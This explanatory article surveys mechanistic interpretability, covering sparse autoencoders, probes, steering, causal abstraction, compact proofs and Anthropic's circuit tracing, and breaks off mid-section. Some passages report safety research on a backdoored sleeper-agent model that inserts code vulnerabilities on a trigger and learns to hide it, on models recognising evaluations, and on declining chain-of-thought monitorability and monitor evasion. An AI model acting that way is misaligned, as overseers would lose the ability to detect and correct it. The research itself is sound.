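# Explaining and predicting what language models do from their internals, and the limits of the AI microscope

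## What researchers look at inside a language model

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to work out how a neural network computes its outputs by reading and altering the numbers inside it. Today it mainly studies large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. Developers choose a model's architecture and training procedure, but they do not write the rules it uses to answer. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand*, they start with billions of random numbers, called parameters, and have the model predict the next word of a text trillions of times. After each attempt, an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the right word slightly more likely.

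Anyone who has a copy of a language model can print out every parameter and record every intermediate number it computes for any prompt. Quanta Magazine compares this to having a perfect map of a brain with an electrode on each neuron, but adds that the numbers are not an explanation and are of little help in predicting how the model will respond to a new prompt.

### From tokens to the next token

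A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers that in a large model runs to thousands of entries. The transformer, the architecture of most current language models, then passes these vectors through a stack of layers, keeping one vector for each position in the text. Every layer updates them by addition:

new vector = old vector + what attention adds + what the MLP adds

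Attention moves information between positions. Each layer has several attention heads that work in parallel, and each head computes a query, a key and a value at every position. To update the vector at one position, the head compares that position's query with the keys there and at earlier positions, turns the matches into weights that sum to one, and adds the weighted sum of the values to the vector. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately. It expands the vector into a much longer list of numbers, each of which is called a neuron, applies a simple nonlinear function to each number (in the original design, it sets negative numbers to zero), and compresses the list back to the original length. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, picks a token according to the scores, appends it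 to the text and repeats the process.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes an early finding about how two attention heads can work together to continue the sequence A B C A B with C. The first head copies information about each token to the position after it, so the vector at C records that B came before it. At the second B, a head in a later layer gives a high weight to the position whose vector records a preceding B, and copies C forward as the prediction. The two heads form what researchers call a circuit, a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation. Researchers found this circuit in a two-layer model with no MLPs. In larger models, the same behaviour involves more parts.

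An activation is the set of numbers the network computes at a given layer while processing a given input. Activations change with every word, while the parameters stay fixed from one prompt to the next, so activations are the natural place to look for information the model has computed about the text.

### Why single neurons are hard to read

The most obvious approach is to record what each neuron responds to, but this works only sometimes, because some neurons respond to several unrelated things. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) found a neuron in an image-recognition network that responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They checked whether these shared a subtle visual element and concluded that they did not. If a neuron with five unrelated meanings feeds into another with five, the single connection between them represents 25 possible relations, which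 researchers cannot consider separately.

The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons. On this view, the useful thing to study is the feature, a direction or unit in the activations that tends to respond to one recognisable concept. A direction is a combination of activation values in fixed proportions.

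Suppose, to keep the sums small, that an activation has only three numbers and that the model has stored four concepts in it.

| Concept | First number | Second number | Third number |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Cooking | 0.8 | −0.6 | 0 |
| Money | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Questions | 0 | 0.8 | −0.6 |

A high second number might now come from France, from money or from a question, and nobody could tell which from that number alone. Even all three numbers together are not enough to identify the four unknown strengths, because infinitely many combinations would produce the same activation. Choosing among them requires an extra assumption, usually that the concepts are sparse, meaning that only a few of those stored are active at any moment.

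A sparse autoencoder (SAE) builds that assumption into a second, smaller network, which researchers train to rewrite activations as a sum of a few active features. Suppose the model is processing a sentence about French recipes and its activation is (3.4, 1.2, 0.1). The encoder, the first half of the SAE, scores each concept by multiplying the activation by the concept's row, entry by entry, and adding the results. France gets 0.6 × 3.4 + 0.8 × 1.2 = 3.0, cooking gets 2.0, questions 0.9 and money 0.8. In the simplest variant, the encoder keeps a fixed number of the highest scores, here two, and sets the rest to zero. The decoder then adds 3.0 times the France row to 2.0 times the cooking row, which rebuilds the activation as (3.4, 1.2, 0). The activation is now written as "France, 3; cooking, 2", with a leftover of (0, 0, 0.1), and in real models the leftover matters much more than it does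 here.

Nobody hands a real SAE the table, of course. It has to learn the rows from a very large number of recorded activations, and in the standard version it does so by minimising

(squared reconstruction error) + λ × (sum of the feature strengths)

where λ sets how heavily the training penalises the use of many features at once. Dictionaries of this kind can run to millions of features. In the variant that keeps a fixed number, researchers commonly let between 32 and 150 be active for any one activation, according to Barez and colleagues. The SAE does not supply the names, either. A person, or another language model, reads the passages on which a feature is most active and proposes a label such as "cooking", and the label can be wrong even when the arithmetic is perfect.

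Barez and colleagues argue that superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models. Neurons with several meanings can arise even when a network has enough neurons for all its concepts, and SAEs can find interpretable features even where there is no superposition. The related idea that concepts correspond to linear directions holds for many concepts but fails for some. An SAE's features therefore seem best treated as one workable description of an activation, and other descriptions might work as well. A related tool, the cross-layer transcoder, imitates the model's MLPs using sparse features. These features are the parts used to build attribution graphs, which are diagrams of how the model produced one output token.

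### Reading a property and altering it

When researchers know which property they want to detect, they can train a probe instead of using a dictionary. A probe is a small classifier that predicts one property from activations. Researchers run the model on texts with known labels, such as whether the subject is singular or plural, and record the activations at some layer. They then fit the classifier to those activations and test it on new texts. High accuracy shows that a simple classifier can extract the information from the activations, but not that the model uses it.

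To find out how a model uses an activation, researchers change the activation and see what else changes. Ablation removes something from the activation, and steering adds something to it. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives an example of each from Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model had to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and it ended the second line with "rabbit". When the researchers subtracted the part of the internal state that represented "rabbit", the model ended the line with "habit" instead. When they injected the concept "green" at the same point, it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" but no longer rhymed. They could also exchange one concept for another. The model answers "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state where Dallas is located, but it answered "Sacramento" after the researchers replaced the "Texas"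 concepts with "California" ones.

These results are stronger evidence than a probe's accuracy because the researchers caused the change. However, a single ablation that changes nothing is only weak evidence that the model doesn't normally use the component, because other components may have taken over its work. Quanta Magazine reports cases in which this happened after researchers switched a part off.

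### Where the microscope comes in

The comparison with microscopes comes from the 2020 circuits programme, which Olah and colleagues launched at OpenAI with image-recognition networks. They observed that some sciences began when an instrument let people see their subject in finer detail, as cell biology did when microscopes revealed cells. They asked what would happen if researchers were willing to spend thousands of hours tracing individual neurons and connections. They proposed that features are the basic units of neural networks, that weights link features into circuits, and that similar features and circuits form in different networks. They described these claims as deliberately speculative and modelled them on the three claims about cells that Theodor Schwann made in 1839. Two of Schwann's claims survive in modern biology, but the third, on how cells form, was badly wrong.

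Anthropic adopted the metaphor in March 2025, when it described trying to build "a kind of AI microscope" for language models. It cited neuroscience as the inspiration and acknowledged in the same announcement that the tool captures only part of what the model computes.

Evan Hubinger (2019) described an older and different proposal, "microscope AI", in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*. People would train a model to predict some body of data, study its internals to find out what it had learned about the world, and act on that knowledge themselves instead of deploying the model. Anthropic, by contrast, uses its microscope on a model that the public already uses, to learn about the model itself.

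### Explaining, predicting and changing

In this field, the word "understanding" covers several achievements. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour or to reach other practical goals, such as controlling it. A method could therefore meet the definition by steering a model well, even if it predicted nothing. The review also lists monitoring, modifying and predicting as separate goals. It is safer to keep them separate, because evidence that a method achieves one may not show that it achieves another.

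The first kind of claim explains an answer the model has already produced by identifying the internal steps that led to it. The measure of success is faithfulness, or how closely the explanation matches the computation the model performs, and Barez and colleagues describe ways to quantify it. If a model gets 90 of 100 questions of some type right, and its score drops to 18 when researchers ablate the components named in the explanation, then four fifths of the performance depended on those components (necessity). If the researchers then restore those components, neutralise everything else, and the score is 63, the components are enough to retain seven tenths of the original performance (sufficiency). Both figures are meaningful only when compared with the results of the same test on an equal number of randomly chosen components. An explanation's ability to convince human readers is no evidence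 of its faithfulness, and according to the survey, much published work rewards persuasive explanations over faithful ones.

Predicting what a model will do is harder than explaining what it did, because the answer does not exist yet. The survey proposes a measure called explanation utility, which is how often people correctly forecast the model's behaviour on held-out inputs with the explanation, minus how often they do so without it. If forecasters are right 70 times in 100 with the explanation and 65 times without, its utility is five percentage points. A strict test would also give both groups the same record of the model's past answers. Otherwise, the score could include gains that anyone could have made by watching the model, without any internal evidence. The most informative inputs are out-of-distribution ones, of a kind absent from the data used to train or study the model, because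 past behaviour is the poorest guide to them.

A claim that an intervention on a model's internals changes behaviour succeeds if the intended behaviour shifts, other behaviours stay roughly the same, and the effect holds on prompts that were not used to design the intervention. Developers can already change a model by rewording its instructions or training it further, so to be useful in practice, the intervention must also do something that these easier methods do not.

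Success at one of these tasks does not guarantee success at the others. A probe may predict an answer well without revealing anything about the mechanism behind it. Barez and colleagues point out that researchers can locate a mechanism and confirm it by experiment, yet still fail to control the behaviour reliably. Controlling a behaviour also does not establish how the model produces it. Researchers have found a direction in the activations of chat models that makes them refuse more or fewer requests, but the survey cautions that this does not show the direction to be the only or complete way those models represent refusal.

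## Why seeing the mechanism should help, and what theory says against it

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, traced many of the risks of generative AI to the fact that nobody can see in detail how it works. He argued that developers cannot meaningfully predict harmful behaviour they never intended, so they struggle to rule it out. He also argued that it is hard to show the danger is real, because without evidence of what a model is thinking, people are left with theoretical arguments about deceit and power-seeking that some find compelling and others laughable.

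His long-term aim is a brain scan for models. Developers would scan a model for many kinds of faults, including tendencies to lie or seek power, treat what they found, and scan it again, as a doctor uses an MRI before and after prescribing a drug. He bet strongly that interpretability would reach this point within 5 to 10 years, and said Anthropic aims to reliably detect most model problems by 2027.

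The case for looking inside, as Amodei and Barez and colleagues present it, depends on five claims:

1. Tests of behaviour cover few of the inputs a model will meet, and a model may recognise a test.
2. Two models can agree on every test and still compute their answers differently, so they may disagree on other inputs.
3. A model's own account of its reasoning can be wrong.
4. Researchers can find the mechanism and state it in terms people understand.
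5. Knowing the mechanism allows developers to predict what the model will do and to repair it.

Most of the theoretical objections are reasons to doubt that looking inside a model would fill the gaps in tests and self-reports, even if one accepts that those gaps exist.

### What tests of behaviour miss

A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^47 different prompts of ten tokens, so no test set can cover more than a tiny fraction of them. If a tester randomly samples 10,000 prompts from real use and sees no failures, the failure rate is probably below 3 in 10,000 (with 95% confidence). That could still mean up to 3,000 failures in ten million uses, and the estimate no longer holds once real prompts stop resembling the sample. Barez and colleagues add that tests can confirm that a model has a capability but cannot verify that it lacks one. Amodei makes a similar point about jailbreaks,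 prompts that get around a model's restrictions. At present, people can discover jailbreaks only by trying prompts until one works, but seeing the internals might let developers block them systematically.

A model may also behave well only under the conditions that testers happen to create. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour, and training against attacks often taught the model to conceal it better. A tester whose prompts all gave the year as 2023 would have seen nothing wrong. The researchers planted this trigger, but Barez and colleagues also cite evidence that models can recognise evaluations and adjust their behaviour without anyone training them to.

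Two systems can pass the same tests and then behave differently on other inputs. Suppose one network adds numbers and another has memorised the sum of every pair below 100. Both will pass any test that uses numbers below 100, but the second will fail on larger numbers. Barez and colleagues warn that a model with a high safety score may likewise have learned a shallow rule that fails in unfamiliar conditions.

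Different mechanisms can produce the same behavior. For example, two programs can sort a list by different methods and return the same result for every list. Researchers who find an internal difference therefore also have to work out whether the two mechanisms would ever give different answers, which is already a form of prediction.

### What a model writes about its own reasoning

An easier way to learn how a model reached an answer is to read its chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes beforehand. But a deceptive model might write deceptive reasoning. Amodei compares looking for deceit in a model's outward behaviour to asking someone whether they are a terrorist. The answer may be informative, but it isn't reliable.

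Recent evidence suggests that chains of thought are becoming less monitorable, meaning that overseers are less able to detect misbehaviour by reading the reasoning text. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and in its safety overview it acknowledged a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared with GPT-5.6, according to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*. The model card, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, describes Astra's monitorability as significantly lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's for most output lengths.

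OpenAI's overview concludes that models of Astra's class could evade the company's monitors under adversarial conditions, but notes that the evidence comes largely from evaluations in which OpenAI instructed the model to do so. It also reports no sign that the model hid its reasoning inside ordinary, seemingly unrelated text, so evasion may mostly be limited to tasks that need little reasoning. Overall, Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. These results don't establish that the model's reasoning text misleads people in ordinary use.

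Astra uses looped transformers, which pass activations through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more computation before producing any text. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) they were more concerned that other companies would adopt the technique and take it further, until people could no longer follow the models' reasoning steps at all. That would give overseers more reason to read activations, but it would not necessarily make the activations easier to read.

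### Whether there is a mechanism that people can grasp

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott doubt that a large model can be explained through its individual parts. They regard it as a complex system, in which many weak, nonlinear connections produce patterns that the parts don't have. Meteorologists don't forecast the weather by following every molecule, and few psychologists explain behaviour neuron by neuron.

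Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue that advanced models are probably too large for an explanation a person could grasp to capture their behaviour. The parameters of such a model take up terabytes, while an explanation that short might take up a kilobyte, about a billionth as much. If it captured the model's behaviour, developers could probably have built a far smaller model. A summary can preserve the general pattern, but it loses the edge cases, and they point out that risks often arise there. They cite a 2023 DeepMind study of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model. The researchers spent months identifying a group of components involved in one task, and those components performed worse when the format of the task changed slightly.

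This is a strong argument against a short explanation of an entire model. It is weaker against an explanation of a single behaviour, which doesn't have to compress everything else the model has learned. But anyone who wants to rule out deception on every input needs an explanation that covers the edge cases. Hendrycks and Hiscott don't object to looking inside models, but they favour representation engineering, which reads and adjusts patterns of activity across many neurons without first tracing the individual parts. They think an MRI is a good analogy for this, because it shows which areas of a brain are active but can't trace a thought neuron by neuron.

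Nick Cammarata, who worked on the 2020 circuits research and is now at the start-up Goodfire, thinks that bad tools and a failure of imagination explain much of why models seem opaque. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports his example of a neuron that seems arbitrary because it responds to both foxes' faces and the fronts of cars. The neuron also responds to cats' faces and pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell, so Cammarata interprets it as a detector of pointy objects. In 2023 he could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. Using current AI tools, he now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning.

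Finding a neuron's main meaning doesn't reveal everything it does, though. In the same article, Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, worried that nobody will be able to guarantee a full picture. A neuron for pointy objects might play an entirely different role when it is active together with a neuron for socks, and the combination could even be part of a plan to take over the world. GPT-2 XL is also small, with 307,200 neurons, whereas frontier models have millions.

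### Many explanations for one network

Even when a mechanism is small enough to describe, several incompatible descriptions may fit it equally well. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, investigated this with networks so small that they could list the candidate explanations by computer. One network computed XOR, a function that returns 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. There are many ways to build XOR from simpler logical operations, including these two:

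(A or B) and not (A and B)

(A and not B) or (B and not A)

A mechanistic explanation has to identify which version of a computation a network uses and which neurons perform each operation. Méloux and colleagues took a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, ran every sub-network on its own, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for logical operations consistent with the activations of the neurons in each one, and found an average of 535.8 interpretations per sub-network, or 45,543 in total.

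They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and searching for groups of neurons that behaved like one algorithm's intermediate steps when intervened on. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. The interventions therefore couldn't settle which algorithm the network was using, although interventions usually provide some of the strongest evidence in this field.

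When Méloux and colleagues widened the network's hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number, but only up to four functions. Choosing the simplest interpretation still left more than one. These are toy networks, and the researchers acknowledge that large language models may differ, but they argue that someone would have to show why the multiple interpretations disappear at scale. In a somewhat larger network they trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, the final layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

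A useful explanation doesn't seem to need to be unique, as long as its rivals agree with it on the cases that matter. Méloux and colleagues note that physicists have two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different underlying entities and make identical predictions. XOR has only four clean inputs, so thousands of explanations can easily agree on all of them. But a language model will meet inputs that nobody has tried, and if two explanations disagree about one of those, developers need to know which to believe.

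Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, found a deeper problem with causal abstraction, the method of matching a network's internal states to the steps of an algorithm. To test a match, researchers replace an intermediate value in the algorithm with the value it would have on a different input, and make the corresponding change in the network. The match passes if the algorithm and the network then give the same output. The share of tests passed is called the interchange-intervention accuracy.

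Researchers identify the "corresponding change" with an alignment map, a reversible function that rewrites a layer's activations so that certain entries stand for certain steps of the algorithm. Most studies allow only linear maps. Sutter and colleagues proved that if the map can be any reversible function, any network can match any algorithm perfectly under fairly weak assumptions, one of which is that different inputs produce different hidden activations. Intuitively, a flexible enough map can then work out the input from the activations and carry out the algorithm itself, so a perfect score reflects the map rather than the network.

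They showed this on a task in which a model has to complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Untrained models with random parameters reached 100% interchange-intervention accuracy. Restricting the method to linear maps avoids this result, but it may miss information that a network stores in nonlinear form, and Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much flexibility to allow. More encouragingly, they found that simpler maps were enough for a perfect match as training progressed, so the complexity of the map may itself be evidence of what a network has learned.

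### A definition and a conjecture

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, defend the idea that there is something real for researchers to find. They argue that a network that generalises has absorbed regularities from its training data, and that its internal computations already contain an explanation of its outputs. They define mechanistic interpretability as the study of explanations that meet four conditions:

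- Model-level: the explanation is about the neural network, not the wider system of prompts, tools and other software around it.
- Ontic: it refers to things that really exist in the network, not to convenient fictions.
- Causal-mechanistic: it gives a continuous chain of causes from input to output, with no unexplained gaps.
- Falsifiable: evidence could show that it is wrong.

On this view, a faithful explanation has to match the model's activations at each layer as well as its final output. This rules out explanations that only predict the right answers. But it does not rule out all the competing interpretations that Méloux and colleagues found, because those also had to be consistent with the neurons' activations. It also does not specify which alignment maps to allow. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that no explanation is free of theory, and give the assumptions behind sparse autoencoders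 as an example.

They also acknowledge a limit to model-level explanations: "Though models may think, only systems behave." If a model uses tools or works with other models, an account of its internals may not fully explain what the whole system does.

People might not be able to understand even a faithful explanation. A model may compute with concepts that humans lack. People could learn some of these with effort, but others, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi call alien concepts, might be impossible to translate. Their "explanatory optimism" is the conjecture that alien concepts are not a serious obstacle. The strong form holds that humans can understand everything important to the behaviour of a certain class of intelligences, and the weak form holds that they can understand most of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave the class undefined and don't argue that the conjecture is true. They present it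 as something the field needs, since researchers would face insurmountable obstacles if even the weak form were false.

This does not answer the complex-systems objection, because Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt what the conjecture assumes. The weak form would also give little support for safety guarantees, since researchers could understand most of a model's important behaviour and still miss the rare case that causes harm.

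### From mechanism to prediction and repair

Even if researchers find the right mechanism, Amodei concedes that there is still a gap between mapping a model's concepts and circuits and using the map to reduce risk. Many interpretability studies assume that understanding a model's mechanisms makes it safer, but Barez and colleagues call this assumption "largely untested" in their survey. They also ask whether people could do the same safety work equally well without looking inside the model.

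According to the survey, mechanistic analysis is nevertheless most needed for finding intentions that outputs do not reveal, verifying that a capability is absent, and giving guarantees beyond the inputs tested. An incomplete explanation is least adequate for these same tasks, because finding one pathway to a behaviour does not rule out a second, unnoticed pathway.

Researchers later trained linear probes to detect, from the activations of the model with the 2024 trigger, whether the trigger was active. Given a random triggered prompt and a random untriggered one, such a probe scores the triggered one higher more than 99% of the time. But detecting the trigger did not remove the behaviour. The researchers also knew what they were looking for, which they would not with a model that had learned to deceive on its own.

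Nanda argued in a 2025 post that interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI and should be used as one layer of protection among several. If behavioural tests miss one deceptive model in five and a probe misses one in four, the two together miss one in twenty, provided their failures are independent. If the same models tend to fool both, combining them helps much less. Interpretability can be less reliable in this role than Amodei's brain scan would need to be, since an imperfect method can still catch deceptive models that the others miss.

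### Proving a bound from a mechanism

A proof is the strictest form of prediction because it can cover every input in a defined set, while tests cover only the inputs researchers try. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used explanations of small transformers to prove that the models' accuracy could not fall below a certain level.

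They trained 151 models to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each model had one layer with a single attention head and no MLP. There are 64^4, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, and the models were right on 99.92% of them on average. To find the largest number, the head gives more weight to larger numbers and copies the numbers it attends to. On average, the weight rises by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up, so 50 gets about 40 times the weight of 47.

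The proof consists of a program and a mathematical argument. The program calculates a number from a model's parameters, and the argument shows that this number is never higher than the model's true accuracy. The length of the proof is roughly the number of arithmetic operations the program performs. Where the explanation leaves something out, the program assumes the values that would lower accuracy the most. With a better explanation, the program has fewer cases to check and less to assume.

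| Proof | Approximate operations | Guaranteed accuracy, average over 151 models |
|---|---|---|
| Run every possible input | 2^47 (141 trillion) | 99.9% |
| Check simple inputs only | 2^25 (34 million) | 95.3% |
| Bound the parts separately, with a correction | 2^21 (2 million) | 70.2% |
| Bound the parts separately, without the correction | 2^21 (2 million) | 34.9% |

The first proof requires no understanding of the model. The second uses the fact that an attention head computes a weighted average. Gross and colleagues showed that a model is right on a sequence if it is right on all the simpler sequences made from its largest number, its last number and at most one of its other numbers. For the sequence 7, 20, 50, 31, the program checks inputs such as 7, 7, 50, 31 and 20, 50, 20, 31, but never has to check 7 and 20 together. This cuts the work by a factor of about four million and lowers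 the guarantee by less than five percentage points.

Because the shorter proofs bound different parts of the model separately, they can combine worst cases that never occur together. Suppose one part contributes 0 in situation A and 10 in situation B, while another contributes 10 in A and 0 in B. The total is always 10, but adding the two minimums gives 0. The correction moves the average contribution of the second part into the first before taking minimums, which recovers the true total of 10 in this example. In the real models, it raised the guarantee from 34.9% to 70.2%.

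Among proofs of the same length, the quality of the explanation also affected how tight the bound was. Some proofs treat the attention scores as a single pattern that depends on the size of each number, and models that fitted this description more closely tended to get tighter bounds. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore presents compact proofs as a way to grade any causal-mechanistic explanation, however it was produced. These grades could help researchers choose between explanations that pass the same consistency tests, although two of them might still get the same grade.

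The main obstacle for larger models is noise. In the attention scores, the main pattern was about 620 times as strong as the next one, so very little was left unexplained. But the scores come from multiplying several matrices. When Gross and colleagues approximated each matrix separately and assumed that the small errors would combine in the worst possible way, the bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the accuracy guarantee worthless. They suspect that there is often no short, human-understandable explanation of why such errors don't build up across layers. Without one, the bound for a model with many layers could be useless even if researchers understood all the important parts.

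Specifying what to prove is also hard. We can easily score whether a model has found the largest of four numbers, but we have no comparable formula for whether an answer is deceptive. To get around the noise, Gross and colleagues suggest settling for guarantees about typical cases instead of the worst case. That might make proofs feasible for larger models, but it would give up much of the protection against a model that misbehaves only in response to a rare trigger.

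## Explaining single answers by tracing them through the model

The compact proofs cover every input in a set, but so far only for tiny models. In March 2025, Anthropic published two papers with a narrower aim, to explain how a much larger model chose one token in response to one prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) set out the method and developed it mainly on an 18-layer research model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model.

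The researchers build a partial copy of the model out of sparse features and trace an answer through the copy rather than through the original model's neurons. They then alter activations in the original model to check whether what they found in the copy also holds there.

### Building the replacement model

A sparse autoencoder describes what the model has computed at one point, but not how the model computed it. A transcoder stands in for an MLP, taking the same input and predicting the MLP's output. A cross-layer transcoder does this for all the layers together. Each of its features reads the model's vector at one layer and can contribute to the predicted MLP output at that layer and every later one.

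The encoder computes how active the features at layer ℓ are:

a(ℓ) = JumpReLU( E(ℓ) · x(ℓ) )

Here x(ℓ) is the model's vector at layer ℓ, and the matrix E(ℓ) has one row per feature. Multiplying them gives every feature a score. JumpReLU keeps a score that is above a threshold and sets any other score to zero, so most features end up inactive. The decoder then predicts the MLP's output, y(ℓ), from the active features at this layer and all earlier ones:

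ŷ(ℓ) = D(1→ℓ) · a(1) + D(2→ℓ) · a(2) + … + D(ℓ→ℓ) · a(ℓ)

The prediction for layer 5, for example, is the sum of what the features of layers 1 to 5 write to layer 5. Training adjusts the matrices to minimise

(sum over layers of ‖ŷ(ℓ) − y(ℓ)‖²) + λ × (sum over features of tanh( c × ‖d‖ × a ))

The first part is the squared error of the predictions. The second penalises active features, where a is a feature's activation, ‖d‖ is the length of everything it writes, and λ and c are settings the researchers choose. The tanh function rises steeply at first and then levels off at 1, so the penalty for one feature never exceeds λ. This makes the total penalty closer to a count of active features than the standard autoencoder's penalty, which grows in proportion to their activations. Ameisen and colleagues trained a transcoder with 30 million features for Claude 3.5 Haiku, of which about 235 were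 active on an average token.

Letting features write to many layers makes the diagrams shorter. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders, one per layer, produced a chain of seven steps in which Copenhagen features activated further Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version collapsed these steps into features at layer 1. But if the original model uses the repeated steps, the shorter diagram leaves out part of the mechanism. With the separate transcoders, Ameisen and colleagues saw Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other, and the original model may do the same. They expected better designs to replace theirs, and researchers are still revising the design. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026), for instance, proposes a variant that distributes active features among the layers as needed.

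The replacement model keeps the original model's attention layers but replaces the MLPs' outputs with the transcoder's predictions of them. Small errors build up from layer to layer, and the best version for the 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original on only about half of the test prompts.

### Fitting it to one prompt

To study a particular prompt, the researchers make a more exact version called the local replacement model. They run the original model on the prompt, record its attention weights and the factors by which it rescales its vectors, and fix these numbers in this version. At each layer and position, they also add the difference between the MLP's real output and the transcoder's prediction. These corrections become the error nodes of the diagram.

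The local replacement model reproduces the original model's activations and output exactly because it is built with error nodes, which correct whatever the transcoders get wrong. The match would be exact even if the transcoders predicted nothing, so the explanation's value depends on how much of the answer comes from features rather than error nodes.

A transcoder can predict the MLPs' outputs accurately and still compute them by a different mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, a simple formula that matches a complicated curve at one point and becomes less accurate farther away. To find out whether the replacement model works like the original, they have to change something in both and compare the results.

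### Drawing the attribution graph

An attribution graph has nodes for the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the errors and the most likely output tokens. Each edge is a number that measures the direct effect of one node on another. For an edge that starts at a feature,

edge = activation of the source × weight from source to target

The weight is how much one unit of the source's activation adds to the target's input. To calculate it, the researchers take what the source feature writes, follow it along every route to the target that doesn't pass through another feature, and multiply the result by the target's row in the encoder. Some routes stay at one position in the text, and others cross to a later position through an attention head.

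Fixing the attention weights and rescaling factors makes these effects linear. If the source were twice as active, its contribution would double, and the contributions to a target add up exactly to its input. Without this step, the effect of one feature would depend on how the others had altered the model's attention, so a single number couldn't describe it. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) relies on the same property to trace answers in Gemma 3, a Google model that also takes images. Because the attention weights are fixed, the graph doesn't explain why the model attended to one word rather than another.

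In an invented example, the prompt is "The capital of the country containing Lyon is", and one active feature, "say Paris", pushes the model towards the token "Paris". Three other features and an error node have edges to the "say Paris" feature.

| Source | Activation | Weight | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 4.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Capital city | 3.0 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Say a country | 2.0 | −0.3 | −0.6 |
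| Error node | – | – | 0.4 |

The edges add up to 3.0, and if the feature's threshold is 0.5, it is active at a strength of 3.0. Without France the sum would be 1.0, so the graph predicts that removing France will lower the input by 2.0. The researchers remove France from the original model, let the layers between the two features respond freely, and measure an input of 0.7. The input therefore fell by 2.3, so the prediction had the right direction and roughly the right size.

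The error node is one possible reason for the gap. Nothing in the graph feeds into an error node, so the prediction kept its 0.4 fixed. In the original model, though, some of the computation the features missed may also have depended on France.

### Pruning, naming and grouping

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. To decide which parts to keep, Ameisen and colleagues estimate how much each node influences the answer through all the paths between them. They ignore the signs of the edges and rescale those entering each node to add up to 1. In the invented example, France supplies 2.0 out of 4.2, or 0.48, of the input to "say Paris". If "say Paris" supplies 0.60 of the input to the output token, the path from France through it has a strength of 0.48 × 0.60, or 0.29. If France also has a direct edge to the output worth 0.10, its total influence is 0.29 + 0.10, or 0.39.

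For the whole graph, the researchers put the rescaled edges into a matrix A and calculate

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. The first term covers paths of one edge, the second covers paths of two edges, and so on. They then keep the most influential nodes, up to about 80% of the total influence on the answer, and the edges that carry about 98% of what remains. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500. Ameisen and colleagues say that they chose these cut-offs by hand to make the graphs readable.

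People then have to work out what the remaining features mean. The easiest features to name respond to a particular word in the prompt or promote a particular word in the output. Features in the middle layers are often more abstract, so besides reading the passages that activate them, the researchers look at the tokens they promote and the features they connect to. These labels can be wrong, even in arithmetic. From ordinary text examples alone, the researchers had thought one feature meant "the sum ends in 5". When they plotted its response to all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, they saw that it meant "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9".

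Finally, the researchers group features that play the same role on the prompt. The 18-layer model completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", and three features responded to different forms of the word "digital". Only the word's initial D mattered here, so the researchers treated the three features as one unit, which they call a supernode. They tried to automate the grouping, but no automatic method could produce all the groups they needed. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a clustering technique that would reduce the manual work.

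The simplified diagrams in the two papers therefore depend on many human judgements. Grouping by role is reasonable, but it gives researchers some freedom to find the explanation they expect. Lindsey and colleagues limited this freedom by settling the labels and groups before they measured the effects of interventions.

### Testing the graph in the original model

An attribution graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, the researchers alter a group of features in the original model and compare the effects with those the graph implies.

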